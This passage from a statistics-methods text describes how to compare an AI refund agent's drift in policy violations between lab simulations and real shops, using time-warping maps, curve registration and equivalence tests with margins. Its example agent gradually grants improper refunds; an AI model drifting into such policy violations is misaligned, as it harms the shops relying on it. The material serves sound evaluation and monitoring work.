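| Burst: all requests in the first 30 days, then idle, nightly rewriting | 1,300 | 91 | 4% | 6% | 6% |

The fast runs separate requests from the other two clocks, and weekly rewriting separates rewrites from days. The burst runs have the same totals as the slow ones, so the two should give the same result whichever clock is used. If their results differ, the order or spacing of events matters, and no clock based on these totals will align them.

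With twenty runs of each kind, the 4-point gap that the request clock predicts between slow and fast runs would be about nine standard errors, compared with 1.5 for the shop's reading. The experiment would take 156,000 requests, 50% more than the original twenty runs.

The researchers then plot all the curves against each clock in turn and look for one on which they coincide. At any given clock reading, they can calculate

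F = nB / W

where n is the number of runs per set-up, B is the variance between the set-ups' means and W is the average variance within a set-up. F is close to 1 on average if the curves coincide, and larger if they don't. A low value from a handful of noisy runs proves little, for the same reason that a non-significant difference does not establish sameness. The results may also fall between the columns. If one rewrite did as much as 29 requests, the first three set-ups would end at about 5%, 7% and 3.3%, and the combined clock would bring them together. The researchers should settle on a clock from these runs before comparing anything with the shop's record.

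But if the simulated shop never changes its policy or prices, simulated days may have no effect, even though real days have a large effect in the deployment.

The laboratory could also test the compression itself by repeating the original run over eight real days instead of two, with the same requests, rewrites and simulated dates. Any difference beyond the usual spread would have to come from something that runs on real time, such as a timer in the agent's software or a model that its supplier updated during the run.

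## Estimating the map from laboratory time to deployment time

Drift can proceed at different paces in the laboratory and in deployment even when both measure time by counting requests, because a request from a real customer may change the agent more than one from a simulated customer. A time map corrects for this by matching each point t in the deployment to a point h(t) in the laboratory run. Researchers then compare the deployment curve f(t) with the laboratory curve g(h(t)). They usually have to estimate h from these same curves, and a map flexible enough to correct a difference in pace can also hide a difference in the drift itself.

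### From one factor to any rising function

The table shows five kinds of map fitted to the refund agent, from least to most flexible. The deployment reading was 4% after 1,300 requests and 13% after 5,200. The laboratory mean starts at 2% and rises linearly by one percentage point every 650 requests.

| Kind of map | Formula | Free numbers | Laboratory readings after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h(t) = t | 0 | 4% and 10% |
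| One scale factor | h(t) = 1.375t | 1 | 4.75% and 13% |
| Shift and scale | h(t) = 1.5t − 650 | 2 | 4% and 13% |
| Piecewise linear, one joint | slope 1 up to 1,300 requests, then 1.5 | 2 | 4% and 13% |
| Any rising function | no formula | no limit | 4% and 13% |

A single factor of 1.375 removes the final gap, since the laboratory line would reach 13% at 7,150 requests (1.375 times 5,200) if it continued past the end of the runs. The same factor matches the shop's first 1,300 requests to about 1,788 in the laboratory, where the line is at 4.75%, compared with 4% for the shop's agent. This 0.75-point difference is smaller than the spread between runs at that stage, so it doesn't rule the factor out. The bigger worry is that no laboratory run went beyond 5,200 requests, so nobody knows whether the line keeps rising.

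Maps with two free parameters fit both readings perfectly because there are only two readings. The shift-and-scale map puts the start of the deployment 650 requests before the start of the laboratory run, which makes no sense if both agents began without notes. The map with a joint looks more sensible because its slope changes just when the shop's traffic tripled, which would mean that each request did 50% more damage in the busy weeks. That may be true, but the fit is no evidence for it, because this map could have fitted any final reading above 4%.

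### How the alignment methods work

Dynamic time warping became well known in speech recognition, where people say the same word at different speeds. It pairs the readings of two series so that the total difference within the pairs is as small as possible. Every reading must be paired, the pairs must follow the order of both series, and the two first readings must be paired with each other, as must the two last. A reading may belong to several pairs.

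Take a deployment with violation rates of 2, 2, 5 and 9% at four successive checks, and a laboratory run with 2, 5, 8 and 9%. Position by position, they differ by 0 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points. The algorithm fills in a grid of running totals by the rule

D(i, j) = |f(i) − g(j)| + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

Each cell holds the difference between its two readings plus the smallest total among the neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left.

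| | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 5 | Laboratory 8 | Laboratory 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Deployment 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| Deployment 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Deployment 9 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the smallest possible total, which is 1. Tracing the choices back to the top left recovers the pairs (deployment first): 2 with 2, 2 with 2, 5 with 5, 9 with 8 and 9 with 9. Warping has cut the difference from 6 points to 1 by using two of the readings twice. Researchers can restrain warping by limiting how many positions apart two paired readings may be, or by adding a penalty for each repeat. A penalty of 3 would raise the warped total to 7, so the algorithm would choose the unwarped pairing, which totals 6.

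Curve registration does a similar job for smooth curves. Ramsay and Li (1998), in *Curve registration*, choose the map h that minimises

∫ [f(t) − g(h(t))]² dt + λ ∫ [h″(t)/h′(t)]² dt

The first term is the difference that remains after alignment. The second measures how sharply the map bends, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A straight map has zero penalty whatever its slope, so the penalty does not limit an overall change of pace.

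Ramsay and Li show why alignment can be worthwhile. Ten boys had their growth spurts at different ages, so the plain average of their curves showed a longer, weaker spurt than any boy had. Marron, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) found the same problem in the chemical spectra of 40 wines, whose average looked unlike the individual curves. Similarly, if twenty laboratory agents each collapsed overnight but on different nights, their mean would decline gradually.

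But registration can also distort curves that need no alignment. Ramsay and Li tried to align a curve with a target exactly half its height, whose peaks and troughs already fell at the same times. With a flexible map and λ = 0.001, the method still warped time to reduce the difference in height. Raising λ to 10 nearly eliminated the distortion, as did cutting the map's break points from 21 to 11. They found no automatic way to choose λ, and doubted that one would be desirable.

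The first term in their formula has another weakness, which is that aligning f to g generally gives a different minimum from aligning g to f. Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric*, avoid this by replacing each curve with its square-root velocity:

q(t) = f′(t) / √|f′(t)|

After rescaling both records to the same length, they minimise

∫ [q_f(t) − q_g(h(t)) √h′(t)]² dt

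The factor √h′(t) stops the map from making a peak negligible by squeezing it, because a narrower peak is also steeper. This "elastic" distance is the same whichever curve is warped, and it is zero between a curve and any warped copy of itself. The basic version has no penalty on h, and Guo, Wu and Srivastava (2022) warn in *Data-Driven, Soft Alignment of Functional Data Using Shapes and Landmarks* that it can align noise as well as signal. The distance also ignores starting levels, because velocity measures only change. Two agents whose violation rates stayed 10 points apart throughout would have a distance of zero, so researchers have to compare starting values separately.

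### When a perfect fit is no evidence

For a measure that only rises, a free choice of map guarantees success. Let f and g be continuous and strictly rising, and let both start at a and end at b. Because g is continuous and never returns to an earlier value, the laboratory run passes through every level between a and b exactly once. The inverse g⁻¹ therefore gives, for each level, the one laboratory time at which the run reached it. Now define

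h(t) = g⁻¹(f(t))

That is, take the deployment's level at time t and find when the laboratory reached the same level. This h is continuous and rising, because both f and g⁻¹ are, and it pairs start with start and end with end. It is therefore a legitimate time map, and

g(h(t)) = g(g⁻¹(f(t))) = f(t)

at every t, so no difference remains anywhere.

Deployments that pass in this way can differ greatly. Suppose the laboratory rate rises linearly from 2% to 10% as time runs from 0 to 1. One shop's agent follows 2 + 8t³ and is only at 3% halfway through, while another's follows 2 + 8√t and is already at 7.7%. The maps t³ and √t align both perfectly with the laboratory, although the second shop has far less time to catch the problem.

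The elastic method has the same limit. For a rising curve, the integral of q² is the total rise, and the best map turns one curve into a scaled copy of the other. The distance is then the difference between the square roots of the two rises. With rises of 8 points in the laboratory and 11 in the refund shop, the distance is √11 − √8, or about 0.49, regardless of the shape of either rising curve.

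Curves with real peaks and troughs are harder to force into alignment, because a rising map can't change their heights or their order. A drift curve that goes from 2% up to 8% and then down to 5% will not align perfectly with one that rises steadily from 2% to 5%.

Differences in timing can also look like differences in size. The refund agent's 13% could mean that it followed the laboratory's course of drift 1.375 times as fast, or that it kept the laboratory's pace and drifted 1.375 times as far at each point. If the drift is linear, both explanations produce the same curve. The curves would differ only if the drift levelled off, because a faster agent would reach the laboratory's plateau early, while one that drifted farther would settle on a higher plateau.

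Curves that bend can be ambiguous too. In *Using Image and Curve Registration for Measuring the Goodness of Fit*, Reilly, Price and colleagues (2004) give the example of a prediction that rises to a peak and falls again, and an observed curve half as high. Doubling the observed curve gives a perfect fit, but so does keeping the heights unchanged and letting the time map skip the middle half of the prediction, which cuts off the top of the peak.

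*Functional Registration and Local Variations* (Chakraborty and Panaretos, 2017) shows that timing can be separated from size if all the curves, before warping, are multiples of one shape and the time maps average out to no change of pace. The result fails if the curves can combine even two shapes. The paper constructs families of curves that could equally well be warped copies of one shape or unwarped mixtures of two, even when the time maps are required to be smooth. The condition on average pace is also a problem for drift, because the question is often whether the laboratory as a whole runs fast or slow. *Amplitude and phase variation of point processes* (2016) describes the separation as "a matter of assumption".

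### Maps that can fail

The map can align the trajectories exactly because it has only one curve to fit. If the same map also has to fit something else, the comparison can fail, so passing it is stronger evidence that the trajectories match.

The map can be estimated using a second behavioural measure. *Latent Deformation Models for Multivariate Functional Data and Time Warping Separability* (2021) assumes that each subject has an internal clock that governs several measures. In the notation of *Depth-based estimation for multivariate functional data with phase variability* (2026), the map for subject i and measure j is ψ_j(h_i(t)), where h_i is the subject's clock and ψ_j is a distortion of measure j that is the same in every subject. The model therefore allows forgetting to run ahead of leniency, provided it does so in the same way in every agent.

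Suppose the refund laboratory also tests how many past cases its agents recall correctly, and the share falls in a straight line from 95% to 75% over 5,200 requests. The factor of 1.375, estimated from violations alone, then predicts that the shop's agent will recall 67.5%. A result close to that would support the factor. A result of 75% would mean that recall had declined at the same rate as in the laboratory while violations had increased faster, so no single time map could fit both. The laboratory might still be useful, because each measure could have its own map. A second measure that nearly duplicates the first, such as the cost of improper refunds alongside their number, would be a weak test because it would tend to fit the factor whenever the first did.

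With two measures, researchers can compare the two records without estimating the map. If f₁(t) = g₁(h(t)) and f₂(t) = g₂(h(t)), the same pairs of values must occur in both records, whatever h is. The laboratory agents recall 80% of cases when their violation rate is 8%, so the shop's agent should also recall 80% when its rate reaches 8%, whatever the date. Plotting recall against violation rate should therefore give one curve for both records, though the plot can't show how fast either agent moves along it.

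A second deployment offers another test. The laboratory could apply the first shop's factor of 1.375 unchanged and predict 13% for a second shop after 5,200 requests. If the second shop needed a factor of 0.8, the first factor would have described one shop's history rather than a stable relation between laboratory and deployment.

Researchers can also use counted events to fix the map before looking at the violation rates. If both records log every rewrite of the agent's notes, researchers can match the tenth rewrite in one record to the tenth in the other, do the same for the fiftieth, and interpolate linearly between them. The violation curves can still differ after this alignment because they weren't used to make it. The events must not be part of the result, since matching a sudden jump in one curve to a sudden jump in the other would make their timing agree automatically. Ramsay and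 Li note that such markers may be missing from some records or hard to date. Guo and colleagues offer a softer version, which favours maps that align the markers but doesn't require an exact match.

When the map does have to come from the curves, fixing the penalty in advance at least limits what it can absorb. Reilly and colleagues measure a model's errors by minimising

∫ [f(t) − g(h(t))]² dt + λ ∫ [h′(t) − 1]² dt

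which, unlike Ramsay and Li's penalty, also charges for a constant change of pace. They suggest setting λ from outside knowledge. A hurricane forecaster, for example, might treat an error of 20 km/h in wind speed as equal to one of 50 km in position. The refund laboratory might decide beforehand that changing the pace by 12.5% is as bad as missing by 1 point, which makes λ equal to 64. For the final reading alone, the best factor is then 1 + 24/(64 + λ), or about 1.19, and half of the 3-point gap remains.

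Reilly and colleagues also report the remaining error and the amount of warping separately, which is more informative than reporting their sum. They fitted three models to 80 years of Canadian lynx trappings and predicted the next 34 years. One model predicted the first peaks in about the right years but made them five to ten times too low, and no amount of warping helped much. Another predicted the heights of the peaks to within a factor of about two but placed them in the wrong years, so moderate warping removed much of its error. The second model was the better guide for planning how much stock to hold over a long period. A drift laboratory with errors like the second model's could be used to predict how bad an agent was likely to get, but not when.

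### One time scale for all tablets

Drug companies have faced a similar problem with tablets that release their contents over many hours. They measure how quickly a tablet dissolves in a laboratory vessel, and they take blood samples from volunteers to measure how quickly the drug reaches the body. If the laboratory curve reliably predicts the curve from volunteers, a company can change some manufacturing steps without another human study. *Extended Release Oral Dosage Forms* (1997), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how to establish such a relationship.

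The company makes versions of the tablet that release the drug at different rates, ideally slow, medium and fast. It measures how each version dissolves, using at least 12 tablets per batch, and gives each version to volunteers. It then calculates from the blood concentrations how much drug the body had absorbed by each time point, and compares that curve with the dissolution curve. The company may stretch the time axis to make the curves match, but it must use the same factor for every version. If each version needs its own factor, FDA concludes that no correlation exists.

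FDA then limits the error in predicting two quantities, the peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. For the versions used to build the relation, the average error must not exceed 10%, and no version's error should exceed 15%. For a version not used to build it, an error of up to 10% passes, an error between 10 and 20% is inconclusive, and an error above 20% generally means the relation is inadequate. Drugs whose effective dose is close to a harmful one always need this second check.

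By analogy, the refund laboratory would need several versions of the agent that drift at different rates, perhaps because they keep more or fewer notes. It would have to run each version both in the laboratory and in a shop, and the same factor would have to work for all of them. The existing factor predicts 4.75% at week 13 against an observed 4%, an error of about 19%, which would count as inconclusive. But FDA's percentages can't be applied directly, because the earlier studies it accepted had 6 to 36 volunteers, whereas the shop has one agent, and the normal spread between agents at that stage is 1 percentage point, or 25% of the reading.

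FDA also advises against using an established relation for a new tablet that releases its drug by a different mechanism. Switching an agent from a notebook to nightly training of its weights would be a comparable change and would require a new map.

### One shift for every property

Materials scientists use time maps to predict slow changes in plastics. A plastic under a steady load keeps stretching for years, and heat speeds this up. Researchers therefore measure the stretching briefly at several temperatures, then slide the curves along a logarithmic time axis until they join into one "master curve" that covers far longer periods. Sliding a curve multiplies all its times by one factor. The definition in *time–temperature superposition principle*, an entry in the glossary of the international chemistry union IUPAC, requires that this factor not vary with time.

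In *Time-Temperature Superposition for Polymeric Blends*, van Gurp and Palmen report that John Ferry, who developed the theory, set three criteria for trusting the result. Neighbouring curves must match exactly in shape. The factor must be the same for every property that describes how the material stretches and flows. It must also depend on temperature in a reasonable way, following one of the known formulas.

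Ferry's second criterion corresponds to testing whether one map fits all measures. If the laboratory runs at several speeds, the third also has a counterpart, which is that the factor should change steadily with compression. A factor of 1.4 at 91-fold compression, 1.2 at 45-fold and close to 1 at the shop's own pace would look like an effect of compression. Erratic changes from one speed to the next would suggest that the factor was absorbing unrelated errors.

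The method tends to fail for blends, because heat speeds up each ingredient by a different amount. An agent whose forgetting depends on rewrites and whose leniency depends on requests resembles a blend, since no single factor can speed up both correctly. Such failures are easy to miss. Van Gurp and Palmen studied a mixture of two kinds of polyethylene that differed about twofold in their sensitivity to temperature. The method seemed to work within the scatter of their measurements, although calculated curves showed that it failed. Even the calculated curves almost coincided over a tenfold range of stiffness.

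They prefer to check by plotting two properties of the material against each other, which removes the time axis and makes failures easier to see. Plotting the refund agent's recall against its violations works the same way. For drift, too, the readings need to cover a wide range. If two shops had both moved only from 2% to 4%, a single factor would probably fit them whether or not it was right.

### Carrying the map's uncertainty into the test

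Any later test has to account for the error in an estimated map. The refund factor equals the final reading minus 2, divided by 8. If final readings have a standard deviation of 2 points across agents, as they do in the laboratory, the factor has a standard error of 0.25 and a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.9. The interval includes 1, so the shop may not have needed a correction.

For a new deployment, the variance of the gap between the two curves at time t is approximately

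Var(gap) ≈ Var(f) + Var(g) + [g′(h)]² Var(h)

The first two terms account for error in the deployment reading and the laboratory mean. The third multiplies the timing error by the steepness of the laboratory curve to convert it into an error in the measure. Where the curve is flat, the third term vanishes, but the curve also provides no information about the map there. Near a sudden jump, the term is very large and the approximation breaks down.

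In a second shop, the factor matches 2,600 requests to 3,575 laboratory requests, giving a predicted violation rate of 7.5%. The factor's standard error of 0.25 corresponds to 650 laboratory requests, or 1 percentage point in the predicted rate. With a run-to-run spread of about 1.6 points at that stage, the 95% range for the new reading is ±3.7 points, compared with ±3.1 if the factor were known exactly. An equivalence test that treats the factor as exact would therefore use too narrow an interval and pass too often.

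The formula does not apply to the first shop's reading at week 13. That reading came from the same agent that supplied the factor, and an agent with a high final reading probably had high readings earlier too. To measure how much this matters, the researchers treat each of the twenty laboratory runs in turn as the deployment, estimate its factor by comparing its final reading with the mean of the other nineteen, and record the gap that remains at 1,300 requests. These gaps show what to expect when runs differ only by chance, and the shop's gap of 0.75 points can be compared with them.

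To check whether a kind of map is too flexible, the researchers can repeat the exercise with runs they know to be different, such as ones with a memory that deletes old notes every week. If those runs align as closely as the ordinary ones, a close alignment with the shop isn't evidence that the trajectories match. The researchers have to include every choice they made in the exercise, because trying four kinds of map and keeping the best one adds uncertainty that the variance formula leaves out.

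## Equivalence tests for drift curves and the choice of tolerance

Once researchers have chosen a measure and a clock, they can test whether the average laboratory curve is close enough to the average deployment curve. As in Robinson and Froese's test of a forest-growth model, the test assumes that the two are not close enough unless the data show otherwise. The arithmetic is easiest to follow at a single checkpoint.

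### Two one-sided tests

Let θ be the true difference between the deployment average and the laboratory average at that checkpoint, and let δ be the margin. The laboratory is not close enough if θ ≤ −δ or θ ≥ δ. From an observed difference d with standard error SE, the researchers calculate one statistic against each possibility:

T₁ = (d + δ) / SE

T₂ = (δ − d) / SE

A large T₁ is evidence that θ is above −δ, and a large T₂ is evidence that θ is below δ. The laboratory passes if both are larger than t, the value that a t-distribution exceeds 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST.

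Rearranging T₁ > t gives d − t·SE > −δ, and rearranging T₂ > t gives d + t·SE < δ. Both hold exactly when the interval d ± t·SE lies between −δ and δ. This is a 90% interval because it leaves out 5% at each end. The chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, because θ can't be below −δ and above δ at once. If θ is above δ, a false pass requires T₂ > t, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Suppose five shops now use the refund agent, and their final violation rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the twenty laboratory runs. (A single shop would give no estimate of how much shops differ.) The standard error of the difference is

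2 × √(1/5 + 1/20) = 1

and t is 1.71 for 25 agents in two groups. If the shops average 11% and the laboratory 10%, T₁ is 4 and T₂ is 2. The 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.7 points, inside the margin of 3, so the laboratory passes. If the shops average 11.5%, the interval runs from −0.2 to 3.2 and the laboratory fails, although the observed difference is only half the margin.

The largest observed difference that passes here is 1.29 points. Even if the laboratory matched the shops perfectly, chance would produce a larger difference about 20% of the time, and the laboratory would fail. If the true difference were 1 point, it would fail about 40% of the time. The five shops contribute four fifths of the variance, so extra laboratory runs reduce it only slowly. To pass with an observed difference of 1.5 points, the researchers would need three more shops or about 155 more laboratory runs.

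### Three distances between curves

A whole curve needs a definition of distance. Let Δ(t) be the deployment average minus the laboratory average at clock reading t, with the clock rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three common choices are

largest gap = max |Δ(t)|

average gap = ∫ |Δ(t)| dt

squared-area distance = ∫ Δ(t)² dt

They can rank the same curves differently. In the table, deployment A is slightly worse than the laboratory throughout, while deployment B is much worse for 650 of its 5,200 requests and matches it for the rest.

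| | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the laboratory | 2 points higher throughout | 6 points higher for 650 requests |
| Largest gap | 2 | 6 |
| Average gap | 2 | 0.75 |
| Squared-area distance | 4 | 4.5 |

If the probes resemble real requests, A produces about 104 unexpected violations and B about 39. A shop that mainly worries about the total cost of improper refunds should therefore use the average gap. A shop that could suffer lasting damage from one bad fortnight should use the largest gap. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, which makes B's score slightly higher than A's even though B's gap is brief.

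Comparing a summary of each curve is riskier. Dette, Möllenhoff and colleagues point out in *Equivalence of regression curves* (2018) that two drugs can have similar peak concentrations in the blood, or similar total exposure, and still have very different curves over time. If a deployment ran 3 points above the laboratory for half its life and 3 points below it for the other half, the overall violation rates would be the same, but the average absolute gap would be 3 points.

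### Passing at every checkpoint

The simplest way to test the largest gap is to run the two one-sided tests at each checkpoint and pass the laboratory only if it passes at all of them. This needs no correction for multiple tests. Suppose the true gap reaches the margin at 2,600 requests. The laboratory can pass falsely only by passing at every checkpoint, including that one, where its chance of passing is at most 5%. Adding checkpoints can therefore only lower the chance of a false pass, though it would raise the chance of a false alarm if the tests were looking for a difference.

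The cost is power, the chance that a laboratory which really is close enough passes. If that chance were 80% at each checkpoint and the checkpoints were independent, it would fall to 41% for four checkpoints and 11% for ten. Readings from the same agent tend to move together, which softens the loss. In the refund example, the early checkpoints are also easy to pass because the agents have had little time to diverge:

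| Requests answered | Standard deviation in both groups | Standard error | Largest difference that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1 point | 0.5 | 2.1 points |
| 2,600 | 1.3 points | 0.65 | 1.9 points |
| 5,200 | 2 points | 1 | 1.3 points |

If the true curves were identical, the laboratory would pass at all three checkpoints nearly 80% of the time, almost as often as it would pass at the last checkpoint alone.

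Fogarty and Small (2014), in *Equivalence Testing for Functional Data*, calculate that with 20 independent checkpoints, each test could run at a level of about 86% instead of 5% and the overall error would still be 5%. This holds only if the true gap reaches the margin at all 20 checkpoints. If it reached the margin at just one, the looser tests could falsely declare equivalence about 86% of the time. Researchers don't know where the true gap is large, so they have to keep each test at 5% and accept the loss of power.

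Fogarty and Small applied the method to two devices that record how much air is in the lungs, the standard spirometer and a newer non-invasive device. Both devices recorded the same 453 breaths from 16 people, and they compared each pair of curves at 25 evenly spaced points. The null hypothesis was that the difference between the average curves fell outside a tolerance band at one or more of these points. The band was ±0.2 on a rescaled volume axis at the start and end of a breath. It narrowed to ±0.1 in the middle because doctors rely most on readings taken when the lungs are fullest.

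To measure uncertainty, they used a bootstrap, which draws samples from the data with replacement. In each round, they drew 16 people, keeping each person's curves from the two devices together, and then drew breath-to-breath deviations to add to those curves. After 10,000 rounds, they calculated one-sided 95% limits at each of the 25 points, and the average curves passed the equivalence test.

The devices' variances failed the equivalence test, both between breaths and between people. Fogarty and Small required the ratio of the variances to stay below a limit of 1.7 to 1.9, depending on the point in the breath, and above the inverse of that limit. At the start of a breath, the newer device's breath-to-breath variance was about 1.5 times the spirometer's, though both were tiny there. The newer device would have passed a one-sided test requiring only that it not be much noisier between breaths.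 The data did not come from a clinical trial, and Fogarty and Small chose the bands only to illustrate the method. They say that lung specialists need to set real bands.

A drift study has the same two layers, with agents in place of people and repeated sets of probes in place of breaths. The variation between agents should be tested separately, because a laboratory with the right average could still fail to reproduce the scattered collapses seen in some of Kongsilp's groups. Five shops are too few for that test, because even if the shops and the laboratory runs had the same sample standard deviation, the 90% interval for the ratio of their variances would run from about 0.35 to 5.8.

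Checkpoints also have to be close enough together that an important gap can't open and close between them. When a laboratory fails, the next step is to find out where. *Automatic Detection of Significant Areas for Functional Data with Directional Error Control* (Xu, Lee and Shi, 2015) describes a method that marks the periods in which two average curves differ by more than a set amount, while limiting the expected share of marked time that is wrongly marked. As with any test for a difference, an unmarked period is not necessarily equivalent.

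### Testing the distance directly

Dette and colleagues avoid the checkpoint-by-checkpoint requirement by estimating the distance between two curves as one number. They assume that a formula with a few unknown parameters describes each curve. The assumption to reject is that the true distance is at least ε, the margin for whichever distance they use, and the test has four steps:

1. Fit both curves to the data and calculate the distance between them.
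2. If the distance is below ε, fit the curves again under the condition that they are exactly ε apart. Otherwise keep the original fits.
3. Simulate new data from these curves with the amount of noise seen in the real data, fit both curves to the simulated data and record their distance. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Declare the curves equivalent if the distance in the real data is smaller than 95% of the simulated distances.

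In one simulation, the largest true gap between the curves was 0.5, within the margin of 1. With ten observations per group, the new test detected this equivalence 23.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% for an older test that requires a confidence band to stay inside the margin everywhere. With 50 observations per group, the rates were 77.7% and 66.7%.

The choice of distance can matter more than the choice of test. Dette and colleagues also simulated identical curves with 50 observations per group, and set the margins so that a constant difference of 0.5 would be exactly at the limit for either distance. The curves passed the squared-area test in 98.4% of simulations and the largest-gap test in 45.7%. Squared area pools information from the whole curve, whereas the largest gap depends on a single point, where noise can easily exaggerate the difference. However, the same squared-area margin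 would also tolerate a difference of 1 confined to a quarter of the curve.

These tests assume that measurement errors are independent, but fifty drift readings from one agent are not as independent as readings from fifty agents. A formula for a smooth curve would also blur a sudden collapse.

Dette and Kokot (2020), in *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data*, avoid the need for a formula by treating each whole curve as one observation. When the margin is a constant κ, they subtract it from the largest gap between the two average curves, so the statistic is negative when the observed gap stays inside the margin. The test finds the points where the gap is at or near its largest, resamples whole curves within each group, and records how much the difference between the averages fluctuates at those points. The curves pass if the statistic, multiplied by the square root of the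 total number of curves, is below the 5% quantile of these fluctuations.

In simulations with 100 curves per group, this test had more power than Fogarty and Small's when the gap stayed near its maximum for a long stretch, and similar power when the gap peaked at one point. A laboratory agent that was consistently a little too strict would produce the first kind of gap. In some simulations the new test wrongly passed curves slightly more than 5% of the time. Dette and Kokot also give a version for sequences of dependent curves, which might suit an agent whose successive versions inherit the same notes.

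Both bootstrap tests rely on approximations that improve as samples grow, and five shops is a much smaller sample than 100. With so few deployments, t-tests at a handful of checkpoints chosen in advance are easier to defend, although they assume roughly bell-shaped results, and one collapsed agent in five would break that assumption.

### Where a margin can come from

Whether two curves count as equivalent can depend on the margin. Dette and colleagues compared how men and women with irritable bowel syndrome responded to different doses of a drug, using data on 369 patients. The largest gap between the fitted curves was 0.178 on the pain score. At the 5% level, the curves passed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.40 but not with 0.30 or 0.35, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the data could have obtained either result.

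The most direct way to justify a margin is by the harm that can be tolerated. If the refund shop could tolerate nine unexpected violations a week, then at 300 requests a week its margin would be 3 points. The margin can differ by direction, because a laboratory that predicts too little drift leaves the shop unprepared, while predicting too much mainly leads to extra checks. The shop might therefore accept a deployment average up to 2 points above the laboratory's or up to 4 points below it. The margin could also change as requests accumulate, like the band for the lung devices. A 3-point margin is generous at 1,300 requests, when the laboratory mean has risen by only 2 points, but with five shops, a test with a 1-point margin there would be almost impossible to pass.

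A margin can also be based on the spread between real deployments. If shops that use the same agent typically end 2 points from their average, an error of half a point in the laboratory average hardly matters to a shop that wants to predict its own agent's behaviour. The estimate of this spread should come from shops outside the test, or chance differences among the tested shops will also move the margin. If shops differed by 10 points, however, a margin of 10 would be too wide, because it would pass a laboratory agent that never drifted at all.

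The margin should not depend on the spread of the laboratory's own runs. Suppose the researchers set it at 1.5 times the standard deviation of those runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin would be 3, and a laboratory that was 3 points off would fail. If erratic simulated customers then doubled the standard deviation to 4, the margin would become 6. The 90% interval around the same 3-point error would run from about 0.8 to 5.2, so the laboratory would pass because it had become noisier. With a fixed margin, extra noise widens the interval and makes passing harder. Drug regulators allow wider limits for some highly variable drugs, but they base these limits on the variability of the established drug, not its new competitor.

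Regulatory conventions offer ready-made margins. According to Dette and colleagues, regulators treat two drugs as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average exposures lies between 80 and 125%. The limits are symmetric for ratios, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. If the shops average 11% and the refund laboratory averages 10%, the laboratory would narrowly fail this test, because the interval for the ratio runs from about 94 to 129%. The rule would be far too strict for rare violations, because rates of 0.10% and 0.13% would count as different even though, at 300 requests a week, the difference is about one extra violation every eleven weeks.

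Another convention, the similarity factor f₂, compares how two versions of a tablet dissolve. If R(i) and T(i) are the percentages dissolved at time point i, and there are n time points, then

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀{100 / √[1 + (1/n) Σ (R(i) − T(i))²]}

Identical curves score 100, and regulators generally accept a score of 50 or more. A constant difference of about 10 percentage points gives 50. That tolerance may be reasonable for tablets, which go from 0 to nearly 100% dissolved, but it is much too lenient for the refund agent. The original shop's readings of 4% and 13%, compared with laboratory means of 4% and 10%, give a score of 81. A laboratory agent that stayed at 2% throughout would score 55 and also pass. Regulators ask for at least three time points, but two are enough to show the problem. The factor also does not account for sampling error unless researchers add an interval around it.

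### Separate margins for level, slope and timing

A single margin for the vertical gap between curves can penalize small timing differences too heavily. Suppose the violation rate jumps from 2% to 10% after 2,000 requests in every laboratory run and after 2,300 in every shop. The largest gap is 8 points, even though the 300-request delay is only a week at the shops' busy pace. The average gap is under half a point. Reporting that the jumps were the same size but 300 requests apart is more informative than either number.

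Möllenhoff, Bretz and Dette (2019), in *Equivalence of regression curves sharing common parameters*, compare individual features of curves as well as whole curves. They often use the formula

y(t) = a + b·tʰ / (cʰ + tʰ)

where a is the starting level, b the total rise, h the steepness, and c the point at which half the rise has happened. In their setting t is the dose of a drug. With a clock in its place, the formula describes drift that begins slowly, speeds up and levels off. They give the example of a drug trial in several regions, where patients might respond equally to a placebo and to the highest doses but differ in the dose at which the drug starts to work.

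Their test of individual features requires the difference in each one, plus an allowance for its uncertainty, to stay within a margin. For drift, the margins have to differ because the features have different units:

- The margin for level can come from the harm a shop can absorb, such as 3 percentage points.
- The margin for slope depends on how far ahead the shop wants to predict. To stay within 3 points after 10,400 requests, twice the length of the test, slopes may differ by at most 0.29 points per 1,000 requests. Shops that rose steadily to 13% while the laboratory rose to 10% would differ by 0.58.
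- The margin for timing depends on how quickly people can respond. A shop that audits its agent every four weeks could perhaps tolerate an onset one week early.

Requiring all three to pass needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason as with checkpoints, and again reduces power. If onset is sudden, the researchers should find the onset time in each run and then average those times, since averaging the curves first would make the onset look gradual. They also can't test timing after fitting a time map to the same curves, since the fit may already have removed any timing difference.

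Möllenhoff and colleagues show that fitting common values for features known to be the same in both curves makes the test of the whole curves more powerful. A common starting level is reasonable when both groups begin with the same model and empty notes, but a common final level would assume much of what the drift comparison is meant to test. The formula also requires curves that bend, but the refund laboratory's violations rise in a straight line.

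### Margins in recent AI research

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, usually to support a claim that a change has no important effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helped them solve puzzles that require many exact steps. They ran each condition three times and used a margin of 5 percentage points. Across twelve models, the encouragement raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which they call consistent with equivalence.

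Three runs can be enough for an equivalence test when the spread is small relative to the margin. For GPT-4o, accuracy on the harder puzzles was 28.3% without encouragement and 29.1% with it, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7 points. A t-test on the runs gives a 90% interval for the difference of about −2.2 to 3.8 points, which is inside the margin. But three runs are too few for a bootstrap. As Guo and colleagues note, three values have only ten distinct resamples, and the lower limit of a 95% interval is the smallest of the three values.

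The 5-point margin is harder to defend than the number of runs. In the same study, telling the models the correct number of steps raised accuracy by 3.6 to 6.9 points. Some of those gains would count as negligible under a 5-point margin, even though they came from much more specific help.

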